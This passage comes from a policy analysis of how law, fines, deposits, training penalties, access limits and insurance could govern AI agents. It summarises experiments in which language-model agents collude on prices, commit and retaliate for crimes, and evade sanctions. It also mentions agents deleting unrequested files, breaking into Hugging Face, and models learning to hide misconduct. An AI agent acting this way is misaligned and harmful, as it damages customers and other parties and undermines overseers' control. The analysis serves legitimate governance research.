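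Kolt's concern about conflicts of interest also applies here. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an A-corp could pay its subordinate AIs by letting them spend some of its resources on whatever goals they have. That would give an AI with unwanted goals the means to pursue them. They respond to the general concern by pointing to the limits on each token, which would reduce the damage, but a human owner might reasonably prefer not to fund such goals at all.

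Like other proposals for identifying agents, the register would be useful even if no AI ever responded to a fine. It would also show sellers the limits of an agent's authority. The storage company could hardly claim that it reasonably relied on a three-year order if the register showed that the agent could commit to only one year.

Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to require A-corps. Someone hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, a dishonest agent can lie about its identity, and some businesses would rather not check. So agents that take significant public actions would have to register, and businesses would have to verify the agents' identities, much as banks do with customers.

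Existing company law only partly accommodates A-corps. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software, and Arbel and colleagues consider their proposal a modest step beyond that. But Tennessee is also one of the states that have denied AI legal personhood, so supporters of A-corps would have to persuade judges there that the legal person is the company, not the AI running it.

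### Who loses a forfeited deposit?

A simpler idea is to require a deposit before an agent starts work and keep it if the agent breaks a rule. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum does this with the computers that confirm its transactions. Their operators lock up at least 32 ether, the network's currency, and the software destroys part of the deposit if a computer signs two conflicting records. This works well because the signatures prove the offence. A log could prove almost as clearly that an agent deleted something without being asked, but someone would have to judge whether an email was misleading.

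The money in an agent's deposit comes from a person or company, and whoever funded the deposit loses it. That could be the parcel company or the vendor, and a vendor that loses a deposit may raise its prices. A deposit therefore mainly ensures that a company pays. It might also influence the agent, but only if the agent takes the deposit into account, needs the money for its goal and cannot count on somebody to replace it.

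Suppose the records agent has $50,000 to spend on storage this year and forfeits all of it after a deletion. If the parcel company refills the account, the agent can carry on as before. If it doesn't, the agent can't pay for storage, and the company's other clients may lose their records. The company would do better to replace the agent.

Large deposits also tie up money. The safeguard pays for itself only if the vendor stands to lose about $1.33 million per deletion. If the vendor could have earned 5% a year on that sum and the deposit earns nothing, the deposit costs it about $67,000 a year, more than the $60,000 the parcel company pays. The vendor could afford a smaller deposit but would then have little financial reason to add the safeguard.

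### Penalties that the agent reads about

In most experiments on language models, the model learns about a penalty from text, such as a rule in its instructions or a notice that it has lost points. The simplest threats and offers have had little effect. *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, tested threats and offers of money on five models answering difficult multiple-choice questions, and generally found no significant change in their scores. The study measured accuracy, not rule-breaking, and the models had no way to receive or lose money.

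A fine can do more when the model has been told to pursue money. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which language models, told to maximise profit, ran two competing companies. Both companies could sell the same two products, and in every round each model chose how much of each to make. The models could not talk to each other, but they could see past prices and quantities and keep notes. The companies can earn more in such a market if each leaves one product to the other.

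The researchers compared markets with no rules, markets where the instructions banned collusion, and markets with enforcement. In the last group, a separate program watched for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended the company. A company could earn back its good standing. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each condition, using three models in six pairings.

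| Rules | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average in all six pairings. The written ban did not reliably lower it, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both companies, the average rose under the ban from 2.93 to 3.60.

This is the best evidence that fines can influence language models, but it has weaknesses. The program based its fines on the same kinds of measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so the models may have learned to keep those measures low without competing much harder. The models also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, and the advice may have influenced them as much as the fines did. The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per simulation, so the fines did not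 stop misconduct quickly.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers built a simulated town with ten agents, all running on one of xAI's Grok models. The agents could talk, work, vote and recharge their energy, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. They chose Grok because its agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation by another company. The researchers ran 79 simulations in four studies.

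In the third study, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere in town, and the software punished the offender if it found the report proven. It imposed 57 sanctions, 54 of them on one agent, Anchor, which committed 233 of the 272 crimes. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the punished agent committed another crime, typically within one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

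Anchor's behaviour is less surprising because it was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and its instructions mentioned physical confrontations. In its written reasoning, it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. The study therefore largely tested whether a sanction could outweigh one agent's instructions, on one model.

Agents could also still expect to gain more from crime than they lost. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly estimated that intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence, which determined how much it earned from work, and that a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even when every genuine report led to a sanction, the expected loss was only about 69 points. A purely selfish agent would have carried on too. The expected loss would have exceeded the gain if agents had reported more than 38% of crimes,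 and it would have been interesting to see whether Anchor then stopped.

The other nine agents may have responded to the risk of punishment. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record made proof certain. But their instructions also told them how likely proof was, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the punishment from the effect of being told about it.

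The two experiments are compatible because the agents had different goals. The market models were told to make money, which the fines took away, while Anchor was told to create conflict, and a sanction created more of it. Kolt is right that money doesn't automatically influence an agent, and Arbel and colleagues are right that an agent can respond when a penalty blocks its goal. The records agent's goal is to finish the employee's task, so a fine payable next month would probably have very little effect on it.

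Other tests have produced mixed results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, language models making single decisions committed fewer simulated crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite a 2026 simulation of a marketplace with 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court. In a third study, models had to decide whether to join a group that punished free riders. Models trained to reason at length often stayed out and took advantage of the others, so a system of fines may fail if agents can choose whether to join it.

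### Penalties in training

In training, a developer can give a low score to attempts that include misconduct. The training process then adjusts the model so that similar conduct becomes less likely, even if the model has no information about the penalty and no preference for money. By contrast, reading about a fine doesn't change an agent's underlying model.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a study in which Chica and colleagues simulated two online platforms whose pricing programs learned by trial and error. The programs were much simpler than language models. With no penalty, they learned to keep prices high without communicating. The researchers then lowered a program's score whenever its price was above the market average. As they increased this penalty, collusion fell sharply, almost to zero.

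Calling retraining a punishment is a little misleading, because it changes the program rather than making it afraid. It requires access to the training process. The parcel company and its client don't have that access, and the vendor may have only a little, so a court would have to order the model provider to do the retraining. If it succeeded, it could prevent deletions at every customer, which no fine on a single agent could do.

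The penalty has to target the right conduct. Idowu and colleagues note that it is very hard to trace a collusive result to particular training episodes or parts of a model. They also warn that harsh penalties could make agents avoid useful cooperation. If developers penalise only the misconduct they detect, they can also favour models that hide their misconduct.

### Removing access

A company can also respond to misconduct by taking away what the agent used to commit it. Idowu and colleagues suggest disabling an agent's tools or its communication with other agents, restricting it to low-value transactions, suspending it for a fixed period or banning it permanently. These measures work even if the agent is indifferent to them. If the parcel company revokes the agent's permission to delete files, the agent cannot delete another one through that system.

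A ban is easy to evade if it applies only to a named agent. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that changes about 1% of a banned model's parameters and releases the result under a new name with a clean record. A platform would do better to ban the developer or the deployer for a while, or to require approval for any new version. This puts the penalty on a company, which has a reputation and customers to lose.

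Removing the access before anything goes wrong is better still. In 18 of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulations, software refused the four criminal actions before they could take effect. It refused 341 attempts, and no crimes occurred. Anchor kept trying, but the block worked without deterring it. The safeguard in the running example and Railway's 48-hour delay use the same principle.

The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the software blocked every action that counted as a crime and the agents could not attack the software. The researchers also have an interest in the result, because two of them designed the record-keeping protocol used in the experiment and all three designed the rule system that runs on it. To limit this problem, they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

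Blocking is harder when a harmful act looks like a useful one. Software can refuse every deletion that nobody approved, but it can't reliably tell whether a permitted email will mislead a client. Agents may also switch to another harmful act that the rules still allow. In one simulation that permitted a limited amount of each crime, the agents began punching after they used up their allowance of intimidation.

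Who runs the software also matters. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them control the checks. No agent committed a crime when that organisation was honest, but when it cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes and it used 55 false reports to punish innocent agents of the other two. Letting every organisation check each action for itself prevented both the crimes and the false punishments. A legal system that punished agents based on a single platform's reports would need a similar protection.

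### Agents that follow the law without sanctions

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue instead that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, and to refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. They are especially concerned about agents in government, where officials could use perfectly obedient software to do things that human staff would refuse to do. They also argue that the law could place duties on an AI without giving it rights or property.

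Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and judgments and reason about how they apply.

This has a clear advantage over fines, because an agent that reliably followed the law would obey it even if nobody could catch a violation. An agent deterred only by penalties will break a rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty, as happened in the simulated town when two-thirds of crimes went unreported. A reliably law-abiding agent would have told the Australian that the fitness class was full, and OpenAI's agents would have stayed out of Hugging Face.

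The main difficulty is getting agents to follow rules reliably. In the simulated markets, the written ban on collusion was a crude attempt at this, and it barely worked. Training seems more promising. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which extra training on documents about a model's intended behaviour cut one measure of misconduct from 54% to 7%. They also cite Anthropic's replays of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The model involved began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 13% or fewer for newer Claude models. That is a large improvement, but even a rate of 1% would be far too high for an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day.

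Developers would also have to decide which laws an agent should follow. An agent may work for a German company on a server in Virginia and send messages to a customer in India, and the three countries' laws may conflict. Some governments have laws that a decent person would refuse to obey. Even in one country, lawyers often disagree about whether something is legal. An agent would be nearly useless if it refused whenever there was any doubt, but it would offer little protection if it went ahead whenever it could find an argument that the action was legal.

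Many laws also depend on what a person knew or intended, so an agent would need some equivalent of knowledge to apply them to itself. It could check whether the act would be illegal for a human with the same information, but it is hard to decide what counts as the same information when the agent has read ten thousand files and used only three.

The proposal would help the parcel company's client much less than it would help Hugging Face. Deleting a file is legal if the agent has permission to use the system, and the client is complaining that somebody failed to take reasonable care. An agent can't meet that standard just by refusing illegal orders. It has to notice that the file is current, that nobody asked for its removal and that no backup exists, and an agent that tries to follow the law can still get all of that wrong.

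## What if the company that owes the money cannot pay?

A court can order the parcel company to pay its client $2 million for the deleted records, but if the company has only $1 million in assets, the client will get at most $1 million. The client may get less, since a bank that lent against the company's vans has first claim on them. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a company also has less reason to prevent the loss.

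### Why companies with few assets take less care

A company can't lose more than it owns, so in the accident model an accident costs it the amount of the harm or the value of its assets, whichever is smaller. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the company's total cost as x + p(x) min(y, h), where x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident, y the company's assets and h the harm.

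A company with $1 million therefore treats a $2 million loss like a $1 million loss. If it is strictly liable, it expects to pay $20,000 a year without the safeguard and $5,000 with it. The safeguard saves $15,000 but costs $20,000, so the company leaves it out. The client then faces a 2% chance each year of losing its records and recovering only half their value. As with the capped vendor, the safeguard would pay for itself only if the company had at least about $1.33 million to lose.

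Negligence works a little better here because a careful company owes nothing. With $1.1 million in assets, the company would save $22,000 a year by installing the safeguard under negligence, but only $16,500 under strict liability. Below $1 million, neither rule gives it enough reason to install the safeguard. Some of the companies least able to pay may therefore take less care under strict liability than under negligence.

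Low assets also make risky activities look too attractive. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The agent that costs $60,000 a year and saves $85,000 in wages can pose the same problem. A company with $1 million adds $20,000 for expected liability and expects a profit of $5,000. But without the safeguard the expected harm is $40,000, so the company and its client together are $15,000 worse off than if the company had kept its clerks.

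### Which companies can't pay?

A small deployer may be unable to pay, because a firm with five employees can now run an agent that handles records worth far more than the firm. Builders can be just as short of money. If the vendor has 50 customers like the parcel company, it earns $3 million a year, which is less than two deletions would cost.

A richer company can also shield its assets, for example by selling its agent through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, but usually only if it abused the arrangement. In 1990 the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by roughly a fifth.

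If a builder uses a freely downloadable model, there may be no model provider worth suing. A volunteer who published the model probably has little money, and the EU's product liability directive exempts non-commercial open-source software. The client would have to recover everything from the builder and the deployer.

Some losses are too large for even a successful company to pay. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies at $5.4 billion, while CrowdStrike's yearly revenue at the time was about $3 billion. No AI agent was involved, but an update to a widely used agent could spread a fault in the same way.

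### How insurance changes payment and care

With $2 million of insurance, the parcel company could pay its client in full no matter how little it owned. How the insurance affects care depends on how the insurer sets the premium. The table assumes that the company has $1 million, is strictly liable, and pays a premium equal to the insurer's average payout.

| | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Client receives after a deletion |
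|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20,000 | $25,000 | $1 million |
| Full cover, premium depends on the safeguard | $40,000 | $30,000 | $2 million |
| Full cover, flat premium | $40,000 | $60,000 | $2 million |

If the insurer checks for the safeguard, installing it cuts the premium from $40,000 to $10,000, so the company installs it. If the premium is flat, the safeguard saves the company nothing, and insurance can make things worse. An uninsured company with $1.5 million would buy the safeguard to protect its own money, but with full cover at a flat premium it would have no financial reason to keep it. Insurers often deal with this through a deductible, the part of each loss that customers pay themselves, but here a deductible large enough to make the safeguard worth buying would be more than the parcel company owns.

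Much therefore depends on what an insurer can check. Shavell notes that an insurer can cheaply verify that a utility has installed a safety device but may be unable to tell how well it trains its staff. Similarly, an insurer could easily check whether a company delays its AI agent's deletions, but would find it harder to check how carefully the company supervises the agent.

The table also shows why a company like this may not buy insurance voluntarily. Going without costs $20,000 a year, while the best insured option costs $30,000. Part of the difference pays for protecting the client, an expense the company can avoid by staying uninsured. Shavell finds that a company that dislikes risk may still buy full cover, but only if it has enough assets to make protecting them worthwhile.

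### The exclusions of January 2026

Ordinary business insurance policies used to cover many losses involving AI because they did not exclude them. That began to change in January 2026, when Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them.

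| Form | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Nearly any agent built on a language model would fit this definition. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. American courts often read the phrase "arising out of" broadly. If a warehouse worker stacked boxes following AI-drafted instructions and the boxes fell on a visitor, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied.

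These forms change less for the parcel company than one might expect, because the standard general liability policy has excluded lost electronic data for about twenty years and wouldn't have paid for the client's records anyway. The law firm Fenwick explains that companies could look to other policies for AI losses, such as a cyber policy for a data breach or a technology errors and omissions policy for liability for faulty software. The vendor may well have the second kind. But the parcel company doesn't sell software, and nobody broke into its systems, so it could find that neither policy covers its loss.

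The insurer W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is a greater threat to such claims. Berkley wrote it for errors and omissions policies, among others, and it removes cover for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. If the vendor's policy contained that wording, its insurer would almost certainly refuse to pay for a deletion by the records agent.

Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. S&P Global reports that AIG and Great American have also sought to limit their liability for AI. The news site The Information reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. The think tank CSIS calls these exclusions "regulating by withdrawal" in *The Insurance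 Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

But insurers that are allowed to use the exclusions won't necessarily do so. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Some may hold back because customers who use AI throughout their business would switch insurers. The strongest claims come from people with a commercial interest. A founder of Testudo, a start-up offering AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to insurers, says many businesses have lost AI cover without buying a replacement. She may be right, but nobody has published a count.

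### Policies written for AI agents

A few companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla, which issues policies on behalf of underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, covers claims that arise when an agent makes an incorrect decision or fails to pass a problem to a person. The limits are $25 million in total for each customer and $5 million for each model, according to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. Armilla (2026) says it also covers improper tool use by agents and includes an independent certification of the AI system with each policy.

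The parcel company's $2 million liability would fit within these limits, subject to the policy's exact wording. If one faulty model caused ten such losses, Armilla would pay no more than $5 million of the $20 million. A liability policy also pays only what a company owes to others, so it wouldn't normally have covered what PocketOS itself lost that weekend.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a safety standard, audits and insurance. Its auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and companies with safer systems pay lower premiums, Fortune (2025) reported. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, got insurance after being certified under this standard. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, and the policy can cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers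 deploy.

Testudo, by contrast, promised not to put customers through "invasive, time-consuming audits", and planned to insure businesses that use AI but not those that develop, sell or customise it. The parcel company could therefore apply, but the vendor could not. Skipping the audit makes the policy easier to buy but makes it harder for Testudo to reward customers who install safeguards.

Another start-up, Harbor, wants to monitor each agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that monitored an agent all year would learn much more about how careful the customer is than one that tested the agent once. But Harbor has raised $10 million, enough to pay for only five losses like the client's, so it would need larger insurers to back it before it could take on many customers.

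### Why agent losses are hard to price

Insurers normally base premiums on past claims. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* points out that even cyber insurance has existed in substantial form for only about 20 years, and AI insurers have far less history. Lawsuits about AI more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, but most have concerned issues like copyright, privacy and discrimination, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent deletes a customer's records. Past claims also become outdated quickly, because a vendor may change its model several times a year.

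A bigger difficulty is that many customers can suffer the same failure at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated inspection system that passes a whole run of defective products before anyone notices. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* lists correlation between losses, along with their size and uncertainty, among the ways AI strains the insurer's policies.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 parcel companies that all have the safeguard. It expects five deletions and $10 million in claims a year, so it needs $10,000 a year from each customer. If the deletions are independent, more than 12 will happen in a single year only about once in 500 years, so $24 million will cover the claims in almost any year.

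Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, and once in 200 years a faulty update makes every agent delete a file. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $2 billion for the bad year. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer's costs rise by $100 million a year, and each premium rises from $10,000 to about $110,000. Armilla's separate limit for each model is a sensible response, but it leaves customers with less protection when a fault is widespread.

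*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* compares insurers' difficulty in judging AI to their failure to understand mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. It argues that insurers should reward companies for managing AI well instead of excluding AI from coverage. Such rewards should work for passwords and backups, which each customer controls, but would do much less about a fault in a model that all the customers share.

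### Compulsory insurance

Most American states require drivers to have liability insurance, and a legislature could require the same of companies that deploy powerful agents. In the running example, this would work well if premiums depended on the safeguard. The parcel company would choose the $30,000 option in the table, and the client could recover everything. A company whose agent saved only $85,000 in wages would rightly keep its clerks.

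Requiring insurance could backfire if insurers can't observe how careful companies are. Companies would have to buy cover that removed their own reason to be careful, and Shavell (2005) shows that compulsory insurance can then be worse than requiring a company to have assets. A law requiring insurance would also let private insurers effectively ban an agent by refusing to cover it.

Shavell adds that such requirements tend to be undesirable when a company's victims are its own customers, because informed customers will pay less for a riskier service. The parcel company's client is a customer, though perhaps not an informed one. Compulsory insurance, like strict liability, is easier to justify when the victims are strangers, as Hugging Face was. For a business client, a contract that requires proof of insurance may be enough. Armilla says large buyers already ask AI vendors for such proof,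 although it has an interest in saying so.

### Minimum capital

A legislature could instead require any company that deploys such an agent to have, say, $1.5 million in assets. That would be enough to make the safeguard worth buying, and nobody would need to inspect the agent.

The drawback of an asset requirement is that it excludes some companies that would have behaved well. A firm with $300,000 might be willing to spend $20,000 on the safeguard and $10,000 on insurance, and its agent might be worth far more to it than those costs, but the requirement would still keep it out. Shavell finds that for this reason the best requirement is always below the full harm, so victims of the worst accidents would still go partly unpaid. If insurers can observe how careful a company is, it is better to let companies meet the requirement with insurance, because a small firm can afford a premium much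 more easily than it can raise $1.5 million.

In AI, a high capital requirement would also protect the largest companies from competition. A low one would be easy to meet but would do little for a client with a $2 million loss.

### Liability further up the chain

If the vendor can't pay, the law could let the client recover from the model provider, which usually has more money. A provider that expected to pay for its vendors' failures could refuse to serve any vendor that had no insurance or that let agents delete files without approval. It could check both once, as a condition of access, whereas a regulator would have to find thousands of small vendors.

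Shavell's analysis supports extending liability to a richer company only where that company can observe and control what the poorer one does. A model provider can see the requests that reach its model, but usually not whether a customer has a working backup. If it can't tell careful customers from careless ones, it may charge them all more or serve only large companies, much as suppliers stopped making materials for medical implants. Customers could also switch to downloadable models, whose publishers can't control how people use them. If they did, extending liability would move some of the riskiest agents to the part of the market where victims are least likely to be paid.

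This remedy makes most sense when a fault in the provider's model contributed to the loss. But the client may then already be able to recover the full loss from the provider, if joint and several liability applies.

### State backing

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators bought the $60 million of insurance then available, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

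The industry has since taken over most of the government's part. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

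*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes a similar system for the most advanced AI models. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and would have to insure against them. A shared fund would also give each developer a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

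The strongest objection to a cap is that it subsidizes developers. If they owe nothing beyond $16 billion, they have no more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $16 billion one, and taxpayers or victims bear the rest of the loss. This is the same judgment-proof problem, but created by law. The fund would also be harder to fill than the nuclear industry's, because more than 90 American reactors can share that cost, while only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, and some of them might not survive a large bill.

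For smaller losses, a public fund could pay victims whom nobody else can compensate, as some states have done for people injured by uninsured drivers. Haykel calls this kind of no-fault compensation a "net". The fund could pay the client quickly without proof of anyone's negligence, but it would give the parcel company no more reason to buy the safeguard unless the company's contribution to the fund depended on whether it had bought one.

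### Punitive damages for near misses

A company can't pay afterward for a disaster too large to insure, and there may be no working court to order it to. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned of harms with nobody liable, suggests making companies pay for the risk of such disasters earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal that risk (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

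Suppose one in ten tests of a hacking model leads to an escape that causes $1 million of damage, and one in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected catastrophic harm is then $10 million per test, which the company would never fully pay for. If courts added $100 million in punitive damages to each $1 million award, the company would expect to pay an extra $10 million per test, which would give it a reason to make its tests safer or run fewer of them. The Hugging Face break-in is the sort of case Weil has in mind, because the known damage was modest but the loss of control could have led to something much worse.

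The amount depends on a probability that nobody knows. In this example, punitive damages would be $10 billion if the chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000, but $1 million if it were one in ten million. Sensible experts could give either estimate, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

American law is also an obstacle. Weil would drop the usual requirement of malice for punitive damages, which a legislature could do. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. A legislature could not override that ruling, though it might be able to impose a similar charge as a civil penalty.

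Like other multiplied awards, these would give companies more reason to hide evidence, so the proposal would need to require companies to report incidents. It can also deter only companies that have the money to pay the awards. Weil therefore also wants developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models are. Insurers would then have the same problem of estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.
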